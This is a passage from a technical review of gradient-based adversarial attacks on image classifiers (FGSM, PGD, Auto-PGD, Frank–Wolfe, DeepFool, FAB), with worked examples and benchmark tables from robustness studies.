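| Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | three networks | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-152 | three networks | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Momentum roughly doubles the transfer of I-FGSM from a single source and barely lowers its success on the source itself, where both attacks succeed at least 98.5% of the time. With three sources, I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM even without momentum. This suggests that small steps overfit to a single source. Adding sources should reduce overfitting, as more training data does for a model, but it should not make small steps an advantage if they were harmful in themselves. I-FGSM usually transfers worse than FGSM from one source, but the images it computed against Inception v4 or Inception-ResNet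 v2 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often than FGSM's did.

Dong and colleagues also measured the angle between successive steps and found that momentum keeps them better aligned. They mention that this increases the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, which might itself help transfer. I-FGSM takes T steps of size ε/T, so a pixel that reverses direction even once cannot reach the ε limit. The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM in these experiments may therefore be partly due to I-FGSM using less of the allowed perturbation.

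Momentum can also delay a correction that the attack needs. In the two-coordinate example, four steps of 0.25 with μ = 1 move v down twice instead of once, because the first gradient still outweighs the second in the accumulated sum. The attack ends at (1, 0) with a margin of 0.2 and fails, although the equal split without momentum succeeded.

Networks with a defence against transferred images misclassified fewer of them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training (2017)* trains a network on images computed against other, separately trained models as well as against itself. Such networks misclassified 7.8% to 15.2% of the momentum images computed against a single Inception v3 model. The rate rose to between 23.3% and 40.3% when Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once in 20 steps. They used this method to win both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, one with a chosen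 target class and one without.

### Transfer since 2025

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, re-ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. For most of them, the source is ResNet-50, the budget is 16/255, and the attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255. Their I-FGSM therefore divides the budget equally among its steps, and it uses the cross-entropy loss. The targets include vision transformers, which did not exist when BIM appeared. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each network misclassified. The last column averages the results for the twelve networks and defences other than the source.

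| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) | Average of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 48.8% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 75.7% |

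I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM to all twelve targets, consistent with the earlier finding. The averages Wang and colleagues report, 27.7% against 30.3%, understate the gap because they include the source model, where I-FGSM almost always succeeds.

The advice that Kurakin and colleagues drew from it does not hold, because the last two attacks in the table take ten small steps, like I-FGSM, and transfer far better than a single step. They differ from I-FGSM in how they compute the gradient. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient by the difference between the average gradient in a neighbourhood of the current image and the gradient at the image. In the formula as Wang and colleagues write it, the gradient at the image cancels, and the attack follows the neighbourhood average (with momentum). This amounts to averaging the equal-split attack's random anchor shift over many shifts. MEF searches for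 images where the loss is high and stays high at nearby images, on the reasoning that another network's loss is then more likely to be high there too.

Attacks that alter the image before computing each gradient succeed even more often. The strongest in the benchmark, OPS, combines image transformations with random perturbations and has an average success rate of 90.4% over the same twelve targets. All these methods need more gradient computations per step than I-FGSM, so their results would be closer to I-FGSM's if every method used the same total number of gradient computations.

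Some of the twelve figures are weak evidence about the attack. The adversarially trained target misclassified 40.0% of the FGSM images, 39.7% of the I-FGSM images and 40.6% of the MI-FGSM images. Rates this close suggest most of these errors would occur on clean images too. Against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating model, FGSM succeeded more often (15.8%) than MI-FGSM (13.3%). As with the camera, FGSM's coarser perturbation seems to have survived more often.

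Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods do worse than the older VMI-FGSM, and they attribute the original claims of progress to unfair comparisons. Their own ranking depends largely on one source network. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning (2025)* uses 18 source models and a pool of 190 defended and undefended networks, but its nine attacks include neither FGSM nor plain I-FGSM.

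## Projected steps against adversarially trained networks

Most of the networks in the ImageNet experiments had learned only from ordinary photographs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training, where the network learns from attacked images, as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

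Here L is the training loss and θ is the network's parameters. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the developer solves the outer minimisation. The network learns to resist only the perturbations that the attack finds, so training with a weak attack produces a weak defence, and testing with the same attack fails to reveal the weakness.

For both training and testing, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker draws a random starting point x_0 within ε of the image and repeats

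x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y))),

where Π is the projection onto the permitted region. Under an ℓ∞ budget this projection is the clipping of BIM, so the random start is the only difference between the two attacks. The attacker can also restart PGD from several random points, and then the attack succeeds if any of the runs changes the label. In training, Mądry and colleagues used one start per image, because every pass through the training data draws a new one anyway.

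### How far the steps can reach

The equal-split attack has Tα/ε = 1, so its steps add up to exactly the budget. PGD needs a higher ratio because a pixel may start at one limit and have to travel 2ε to the other. A ratio of 2 is enough for every pixel to reach either limit if every step moves toward it. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random start leaves a pixel too far from its target limit to reach it, which is 1 − Tα/(2ε) when the ratio is below 2.

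| Attack | ε | α | T | Tα/ε | Chance of starting too far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training and testing | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 | 33% |
| MNIST, longer test | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.33 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, training and testing | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, longer test | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 0% |

The MNIST values are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 values are on a scale from 0 to 255. The table is based on the assumption that the longer MNIST test kept the same step size. It also doesn't account for the limits of the brightness scale, which shorten the distance for the many black pixels in MNIST.

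The steps add up to more than the budget in all four cases, so the attacker needs the projection. The two shorter attacks still cannot move every pixel to its best limit. In the 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, a pixel that starts at the wrong limit needs eight steps to cross. The remaining twelve leave room for six wrong steps and six to undo them.

### How much accuracy the extra steps remove

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.2% of clean images but only 6.4% of FGSM images. After adversarial training, it was far more accurate under attack. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks and the number of gradients the attacker computes per image.

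| Network | Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
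| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack overstates the network's accuracy under attack by about 10 points compared with a 20-step attack. Accuracy falls by about one point per added step from one step to seven, and by about a third of a point per added step from seven to 20. On MNIST, increasing the number of gradients from 100 to 2,000 lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points.

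The PGD images also transfer slightly better than FGSM images if the source is an independently trained copy of the defended CIFAR-10 network. The target's accuracy is 64.2% on the PGD images and 67.0% on the FGSM images. With a normally trained source, FGSM images transfer better, as they usually did on ImageNet, but only by 0.4 points, and neither attack lowers the target's accuracy much.

### Where the random starts end

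To test whether PGD misses points with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five example images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted region would be. On a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

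The MNIST accuracies support this. One run of 40 steps lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, and twenty runs together lower it by only 8.4, so most of the successes fall on the same images each time. If every image had the same 5.6% chance of changing label in each run, and the runs were independent, twenty runs would fool about two thirds of the images.

In other functions, the starting point can decide whether the attack succeeds. One example is the earlier two-coordinate margin m(u, v) = 1.2 − u + 0.3v − 1.6uv, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1. If PGD takes very small steps until it stops making progress, a start with u + v above −0.4375 leads to the corner (1, 1), where the margin is −1.1. Any other start leads to (−1, −1), where the margin is 0.3 and every small permitted move raises it. A random start therefore fails 31% of the time, and five random starts all fail about 0.3% of the time.

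Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. They concluded that a network that resists PGD should resist gradient-based attacks in general. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist, but thought them hard to find with gradients.

Later tests mostly support the conjecture for their own networks, though PGD missed some images. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 44.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network under a stronger set of attacks. The copy tested there has a clean accuracy of 87.1% instead of 87.3%, so it may come from a different training run. On the MNIST network, the most effective single attack was Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.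 It left 88.6% accuracy without computing any gradients, less than PGD left after computing 2,000 gradients. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which concerns gradient attacks, but it shows that PGD can overstate robustness even with many restarts.

### Adjusting the step size during the attack

Any fixed step size is a compromise, because long steps cross the permitted region quickly but overshoot, while short steps may never get far from the start. Croce and Hein add that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few steps, so using many steps is poor evidence that an attack is strong.

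Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to carry a pixel from one limit to the other. Each update combines the new step with a quarter of the previous movement:

z = Π(x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k))),

x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_(k−1))).

Only the first step has no previous movement to add. In the two-coordinate example, with η = 2 and a start at the origin, the attack takes this path:

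| Step | Point reached | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (−0.25, 0.25) | 1.625 |
| 3 | (0.375, −0.375) | 0.94 |
| 4 | (1, 0.5) | −0.45 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | −1.1 |

The first two steps make the margin worse, but the attack reaches the best corner on the fifth step. Without the momentum term, it would alternate forever between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) at this step length.

Momentum does not always prevent such cycles, so Auto-PGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shorten because the attack explores widely at first and then makes finer adjustments. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either condition holds:

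- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found so far. In the example without momentum, only every second step lowers the margin, so the first condition applies. The attack halves the step size to 1, which is still too long, and returns to the origin. At the next checkpoint it halves the step size to 0.5, which is the size BIM used to reach the best corner.

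Even if the attack halves its step at every checkpoint, the smallest step in a 100-step run is ε/64, and the nominal step lengths add up to about 78ε. It can therefore correct many early mistakes, whereas the equal-split attack has no extra distance for corrections.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six used three step sizes, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. All the attacks took the same number of steps. The table compares the networks' average accuracy under Auto-PGD with their average accuracy under the fixed-step version that most often did best, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

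| Function attacked | Fixed steps | Auto-PGD | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Scaled margin | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The scaled margin divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. Auto-PGD gains one or two points over a well-chosen fixed step, and the attacker doesn't have to find that step for each network. Where Auto-PGD did worse, the longest fixed step was usually the best because the networks' gradients were misleading.

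Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the margin gains more than four points, far more than the better step sizes do. A gain of that size could explain the equal split's lead over PGD in Balda and colleagues' tests. But the effect varies between networks. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a margin loss against their own MNIST network, 40 steps left 94.0% accuracy, slightly more than the 93.2% with cross-entropy. One reason is that the cross-entropy gradient can shrink to zero in computer arithmetic when a network is extremely confident, while the margin's gradient does not depend on that confidence.

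### Starting in a larger ℓ1 region

Choosing the step is harder under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes. The best step for a linear model puts the whole budget into the value with the steepest slope. That is usually impossible with a common CIFAR-10 budget of 12, because brightness runs from 0 to 1 and no value can change by more than 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) adds the brightness limits to the linear problem. The best step then moves the value with the steepest slope to its limit, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out. For random images, this typically changes more than 24 of the 3,072 values.

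The projection must also keep each value within the brightness limits. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ℓ1 budget first and then clipped the brightness, which can leave most of the budget unused. Suppose two values start at 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and a step raises them by 0.8 and 0.4. Projecting onto the budget gives changes of 0.4 and 0, and clipping the first value at 1 reduces them to 0.1 and 0. The nearest point that satisfies both limits has changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which uses the full 0.4. Croce and Hein showed how to compute this exact projection in about the same time as the two-step method.

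The ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD begins by changing a fifth of the values in each step, then changes fewer as the best perturbation found becomes sparser. The most damaging perturbations tend to lie on edges and corners of the ℓ1 region, which an attack confined to that region may take many steps to find. The same points lie in the interior of a larger region, so the attack spends 30% of its steps in a region of radius 3ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the permitted region itself. Before each reduction, it projects its current result onto the smaller region. The early points exceed the budget, but the attack uses them only to find a good place to continue.

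Croce and Hein compared this attack with SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD that changes a fixed share of the values in each step. After 100 steps, the new attack left lower accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. The twelfth network had misleading gradients, and Square Attack did better than both attacks against it. On the two networks where they plotted the contributions separately, the attack with the shrinking region did better than a similar one that stayed within the budget throughout.

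### Moving part of the way to a corner

The Frank–Wolfe attack doesn't need a projection, and unlike the equal-split attack it can undo an early mistake. At every step the attacker solves the linear problem over the whole permitted region, centred on the clean image, and then moves only part of the way to the solution. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, adapted this method, which dates from 1956. Applied to the margin under an ℓ∞ budget, and without their momentum term, a step is

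v_t = x − ε · sign(∇m(x_t)), x_(t+1) = x_t + γ(v_t − x_t),

with γ between 0 and 1. The target v_t is always a corner of the permitted region. The new point lies on the straight line between x_t and that corner, so it stays within the budget. With a single step and γ = 1, the attack takes the same step as FGSM does on the function it attacks.

In the two-coordinate example with γ = 0.25, the first step goes to (0.25, −0.25), as in the equal-split attack with T = 4. Each later step moves a quarter of the remaining distance toward (1, 1). After four steps the attack is at (0.68, 0.47), where the margin is 0.14, so the label hasn't changed yet. By then the equal-split attack had reached a margin of −0.45. But the fifth Frank–Wolfe step changes the label, and further steps come arbitrarily close to the best corner, which the equal-split attack never reaches.

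The equal-split perturbation is the average of the T corner directions, so a wrong first step counts as much as the last one. In Frank–Wolfe with constant γ, each new step multiplies the weight of every earlier step by 1 − γ, so a wrong first step counts less as the attack continues.

The attacker can also measure how much the linear model still promises. For the margin under an ℓ∞ budget this quantity, the Frank–Wolfe gap, is

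Σ |gᵢ| · (ε + sign(gᵢ) · ηᵢ),

where g is the current gradient and η the perturbation so far. Each pixel contributes its slope times its distance from the limit that the slope favours. A gap of zero means that the linear model offers no further improvement, though another part of the region may be better. In the example, the gap is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the attack succeeds only at the first. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least in proportion to 1/√T for a smooth function, so guaranteeing half the gap takes four times as many steps.

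They report that their attack was faster than existing white-box attacks on MNIST and ImageNet and changed the images less. The changes are smaller because averaging leaves many pixels short of their limits. This is not an advantage by itself under a fixed budget, since the attacker may use all of ε.

Frank–Wolfe looks more useful under an ℓ1 budget, where projection takes more computation and each corner of the allowed region changes a single value. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tested a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 64/255. Ten steps of Frank–Wolfe lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1% while changing fewer than three values per image on average, whereas PGD lowered it to 94.2%. The first Frank–Wolfe step caused most of the drop, lowering accuracy to 92.9%.

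This is a weak test of PGD because the budget is about a forty-eighth of the 12 that Croce and Hein used, and Korotkova and Katrutsa did not include Croce and Hein's ℓ1 attack. The running times are also hard to interpret. Ten steps took 13 milliseconds with Frank–Wolfe and 1,305 with PGD, but FGSM, which needs only one gradient and no ℓ1 projection, took 154. Most of the gap between Frank–Wolfe and PGD must therefore come from differences in the code or in how Korotkova and Katrutsa grouped images for processing. The more elaborate Frank–Wolfe variants they tried brought no clear improvement over the basic one.

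### What each step costs

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass, and adversarial training runs the attack at every update. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps in their CIFAR-10 training, so each update required eight forward-backward passes instead of one.

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, try to reduce the computation within each step rather than take fewer steps. They compare a layer's input with its input at the previous attack step and reuse the layer's previous output if the relative change is below a threshold ρ. Otherwise they recompute the layer. A reused output no longer depends on the current image, so standard software would return a zero gradient for that layer. They therefore send the gradient back through the layer's weights as if they had recomputed the output.

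This works because the signals inside the network soon change much less from step to step. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the input to one late layer changed by 47% at the first measured step and by 9.5% at the fifth. In an adversarially trained version, it changed by 9.1% and 0.6%. Mądry and colleagues saw the effect in the loss, which rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

Hou and colleagues found that a normally trained network's gradients still changed by up to 74% from one step to the next at the tenth measured step, depending on the layer. In the adversarially trained network, the largest change was 20%. They describe the gradients as highly similar after a few steps, which does not match their measurements for the normally trained network. An old gradient is therefore a poor approximation of the current one on an ordinary network, even late in the attack, and a much better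 one on an adversarially trained network.

With the same amount of computation, their attack lowered accuracy more than PGD, BIM and MI-FGSM did on three image datasets, and its advantage was clearest when little computation was allowed. They also used the attack for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. During training, the threshold either stayed constant or fell from 0.1 to zero, and it fell faster for larger values of a parameter λ.

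| Attack used in training | Share of operations computed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100% | 80.2% | 48.8% |
| Constant ρ = 0.025 | 45.2% | 80.5% | 48.8% |
| Constant ρ = 0.03 | 32.1% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| Falling ρ, λ = 3 | 55.7% | 81.1% | 48.9% |
| Falling ρ, λ = 2 | 44.1% | 82.3% | 47.5% |
| Falling ρ, λ = 1 | 28.4% | 85.3% | 43.7% |

Hou and colleagues claim comparable results with 30% of the original computation, but their table supports a smaller saving. The two settings closest to 30% lose 3.4 and 5.1 points of robust accuracy, and no setting in the table avoids a loss with less than 45%. These percentages count operations rather than running time. A reused layer still needs a multiplication on the backward pass, so the time saved is probably smaller.

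An attacker can often save more gradient computations by using the steps better. Qin and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 defence with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradients per image, and reported 52.81% accuracy. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD lowered the defence's accuracy to 52.85% with 900 gradients per image, using nine runs of 100 steps that each aimed at a different wrong class.

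### Current tests and scores

That nine-run attack is one of four in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard set. The others are a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack with 5,000 trials. The network counts as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. The settings are the same for every network, so developers can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

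In 2020, Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks with published robustness figures, excluding defences that use randomness. They measured lower robustness than published for every network except Qin and colleagues', where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. For 13 networks, the measured figure was more than ten points lower. Some of the attacks also succeeded where others failed. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy run of Auto-PGD but 0% under the nine-run version.

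The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. According to the accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, developers might design defences specifically to withstand AutoAttack, so the organisers also accept results from attacks tailored to a single defence. These tailored attacks matter most for networks that AutoAttack flags as possibly less robust than they appear.

The leaderboard shows how much adversarial training has improved since 2017. In *Initial Query*, Carlini reproduces a version of the CIFAR-10 ranking with entries up to 2024. The top network, a 2023 model trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, has a clean accuracy of 93.3% and a robust accuracy of 71.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

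ImageNet is harder. Croce and Hein tested only one ImageNet network under an ℓ∞ budget in 2020. It classified 63.4% of clean images correctly and 27.6% under AutoAttack, even though the budget was only 4/255. Its developers had reported 33.4% accuracy under attack.

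## DeepFool and other attacks that step until the label changes

Robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 gives no information about how close the surviving images are to being misclassified. One of them may need a change of 9/255 and another a change of 90/255. Minimum-perturbation attacks measure this distance by solving

minimise ‖η‖ subject to m(x + η) ≤ 0,

whereas a fixed-budget attack minimises m(x + η) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, argue that the minimum-perturbation problem is much harder. An attacker who leaves the permitted region can clip the image back into it, but there is no such formula for returning to a network's decision boundary, the set of points where the margin is zero.

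### The shortest step to a margin of zero

The best-known minimum-perturbation attack is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, first derive for two classes. At the current point x_t, the attacker replaces the margin by its linear model and looks for the shortest step s that brings this model to zero:

m(x_t) + sᵀ∇m(x_t) = 0.

As in the one-step ℓ2 attack, the best direction is straight against the gradient. The length is the smallest budget that works on paper, m(x_t)/‖∇m(x_t)‖₂, which gives

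s_t = −m(x_t)∇m(x_t)/‖∇m(x_t)‖₂².

The denominator is the squared norm of the gradient, where one factor of the norm scales the gradient to unit length and the other sets the length of the step. The attacker doesn't choose a perturbation budget or a number of steps.

With a single input, the formula becomes −m/m′, the step in Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. An image has many pixels, but there is only one equation to solve, so the linear model is zero at infinitely many points, and DeepFool moves to the closest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify this as an existing technique, the normal flow method.

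Like Newton's method, DeepFool converges fast near a zero of the margin m. If m has curvature constant β in the ℓ2 norm, its absolute value after a step is at most (β/2)m²/‖∇m‖₂², where m and ∇m are evaluated before the step. For the same gradient norm, halving the margin before a step cuts this bound to a quarter.

DeepFool can also diverge. In the one-coordinate SVM example with γ = 10, it follows the gradient at −0.2 away from the boundary, as ordinary gradient descent does. Its steps keep getting shorter, and the label never changes.

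### Which class to aim for, and when to stop

With more than two classes, there is one boundary for each wrong class l. The linear model puts it at a distance of

(f_c − f_l) / ‖∇(f_c − f_l)‖₂,

and DeepFool steps towards the nearest. This may not be the boundary with the runner-up. If class A trails by 1 and the gap has a gradient of length 1, its boundary is 1 away. If class B trails by 2 but the gradient has length 5, its boundary is only 0.4 away. To compare all the classes, the attacker needs a gradient for each, which means 1,000 gradients per step on ImageNet.

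Here c is the label the network gives the clean image, even if that label is wrong. DeepFool repeats the step until the label changes. If the margin is convex along the path, the linear model never lies above the margin, so each step stops at or before the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. They describe this overshoot as a final adjustment, but an implementation should also include the overshoot when testing the label, or the loop may never end.

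### The same step in other norms

To reach zero on the linear model along any direction d that lowers the margin, the attacker takes the step

s = −m · d / (gᵀd), where g = ∇m.

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2019), in *SmoothFool*, use this scaling with a blurred gradient as d, because they want smooth perturbations. For the shortest step in an ℓp norm, the best direction is the one from the fixed-budget attack, d = −sign(g) ⊙ |g|^(q−1) with q = p/(p − 1). Then gᵀd is minus the sum of |gᵢ|^q, which equals −‖g‖_q^q, and so

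s = −m · sign(g) ⊙ |g|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^q.

This step has length m/‖g‖_q, the smallest possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the same formula, but the 2018 preprint by Balda and colleagues has ‖g‖_q^(q−1) in the denominator. That power is correct for a fixed budget, where the step must have length ε. With m in place of ε, it gives a step of length m instead of m/‖g‖_q. In the four-pixel example, where ‖g‖₂ is 5 and ‖g‖₁ is 9, the printed formula makes the ℓ2 step five times too long and the ℓ∞ step nine times too long. Doubling all the scores leaves every label unchanged, so the step shouldn't change either, but under the printed formula it doubles.

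### Reaching the boundary at the wrong place

This time the attacker has no fixed budget and wants the shortest ℓ2 perturbation from the origin that changes the label. DeepFool misses it when the two-coordinate margin is m(u, v) = 1.2 − u + 0.3v − 1.6uv.

| Step | Starting point | Gradient | Move | Point reached | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.3) | (1.10, −0.33) | (1.10, −0.33) | 0.58 |
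| 2 | (1.10, −0.33) | (−0.47, −1.46) | (0.12, 0.36) | (1.22, 0.03) | −0.07 |

DeepFool stops after two steps with a perturbation of length 1.22, or 1.24 with the overshoot. The nearest boundary point, (0.78, 0.44), is 0.90 from the origin, so even without the overshoot the perturbation is about 36% longer than necessary.

Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to the predicted boundary, and the formula does not use the clean input. The second step corrects the drop in v but does not undo any of the 1.10 that the first step added to u. At the nearest boundary point, the perturbation must point opposite to the gradient there, because otherwise the attacker could move along the boundary and end closer to the clean input. At (1.22, 0.03), the two directions differ by 56 degrees.

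Going past the boundary accounts for little of the excess, since moving straight back towards the origin until the margin is zero shortens the perturbation only to 1.16. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, though they believe it comes close in practice.

### DeepFool against FGSM

In their experiments, DeepFool usually changed the label in fewer than three steps. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 length to the image's, and the time needed for one image.

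| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | DeepFool time | FGSM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

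DeepFool's perturbations are between 3.5 and 25 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method, but take four to ten times as long to compute. An optimisation method from 2013 found perturbations almost as small on the Network in Network classifier (0.024, against DeepFool's 0.023), but took over 50 seconds per image.

The comparison with FGSM exaggerates the benefit of recomputing the gradient. FGSM used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so the difficult images determined the perturbation size for the easy ones. The ℓ2 norm also puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because its sign step is designed for ℓ∞. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in ℓ∞, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

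Zhang and colleagues removed the first of these handicaps by searching for FGSM's best step size. FGSM still fooled 24.9% of MNIST images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, while PGD fooled 73.7%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also continued training their networks on attacked images. Five extra passes through DeepFool images lowered Network in Network's error on clean images from 11.5% to 11.2%, while FGSM images raised it to 21.2%. Training on DeepFool images made the networks more robust, while training on FGSM images sometimes made them less robust. The researchers suspect that FGSM's perturbations were too large, and found that doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations also reduced robustness. But they measured robustness with DeepFool itself, so the improvement may not extend to stronger attacks.

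### Reading a distance as success or failure

A minimum-perturbation attack returns a distance d(x) for each image, the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation it found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, convert these distances into robust accuracy at any budget:

robust accuracy at ε = share of images with d(x) > ε.

An image that the network misclassifies without an attack has a distance of zero. Because one run gives a distance for every image, it also gives robust accuracy at every ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack such as PGD needs a new run for each ε. If the network classifies every clean image correctly, the median distance is the ε at which robust accuracy falls to 50%.

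When DeepFool succeeds, the result is certain because the attack has found a perturbation that fits the budget. A failure doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists, because d(x) is only an upper bound on the true distance. In the two-coordinate example with an ℓ2 budget of 1, DeepFool's distance of 1.22 counts as a failure, although there is a boundary point 0.90 away. Shrinking DeepFool's perturbation to length 1 doesn't change the label, since the margin there is still 0.17. Robust accuracy calculated from DeepFool's distances may therefore be too high.

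The conversion works only in the norm that the attack minimised. A perturbation chosen for its small ℓ2 length may change a few pixels by large amounts and exceed an ℓ∞ budget that another perturbation would meet.

### Pulling each step back towards the clean image

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB to stay close to the clean image x. It uses the same linear model of the boundary as DeepFool, but finds two points on it: P(x_t), the nearest to the current point, and P(x), the nearest to the clean image. The basic step is a weighted average:

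x_(t+1) = (1 − α)P(x_t) + αP(x).

Both points lie on the predicted boundary, which is flat, so their weighted average does too. The weight α is the current point's distance from that boundary divided by the sum of both distances, capped at 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The cap is low because the linear model is computed at x_t and may be badly wrong near x.

FAB moves 5% further than the predicted boundary on these two datasets. When the label changes, it records the point, moves a tenth of the way back to the clean image, and continues. In the two-coordinate example, the first misclassified point is 1.15 from the origin, and the next three are at 1.03, 0.97 and 0.94. At the end, FAB searches the line between its best point and the clean image for a closer boundary crossing.

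DeepFool ignores the brightness limits when it computes a step and clips the pixels afterwards, which can move the image off the predicted boundary. FAB includes the limits when it calculates P.

The table gives average robust accuracy over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five budgets each. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Norm | DeepFool | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
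|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
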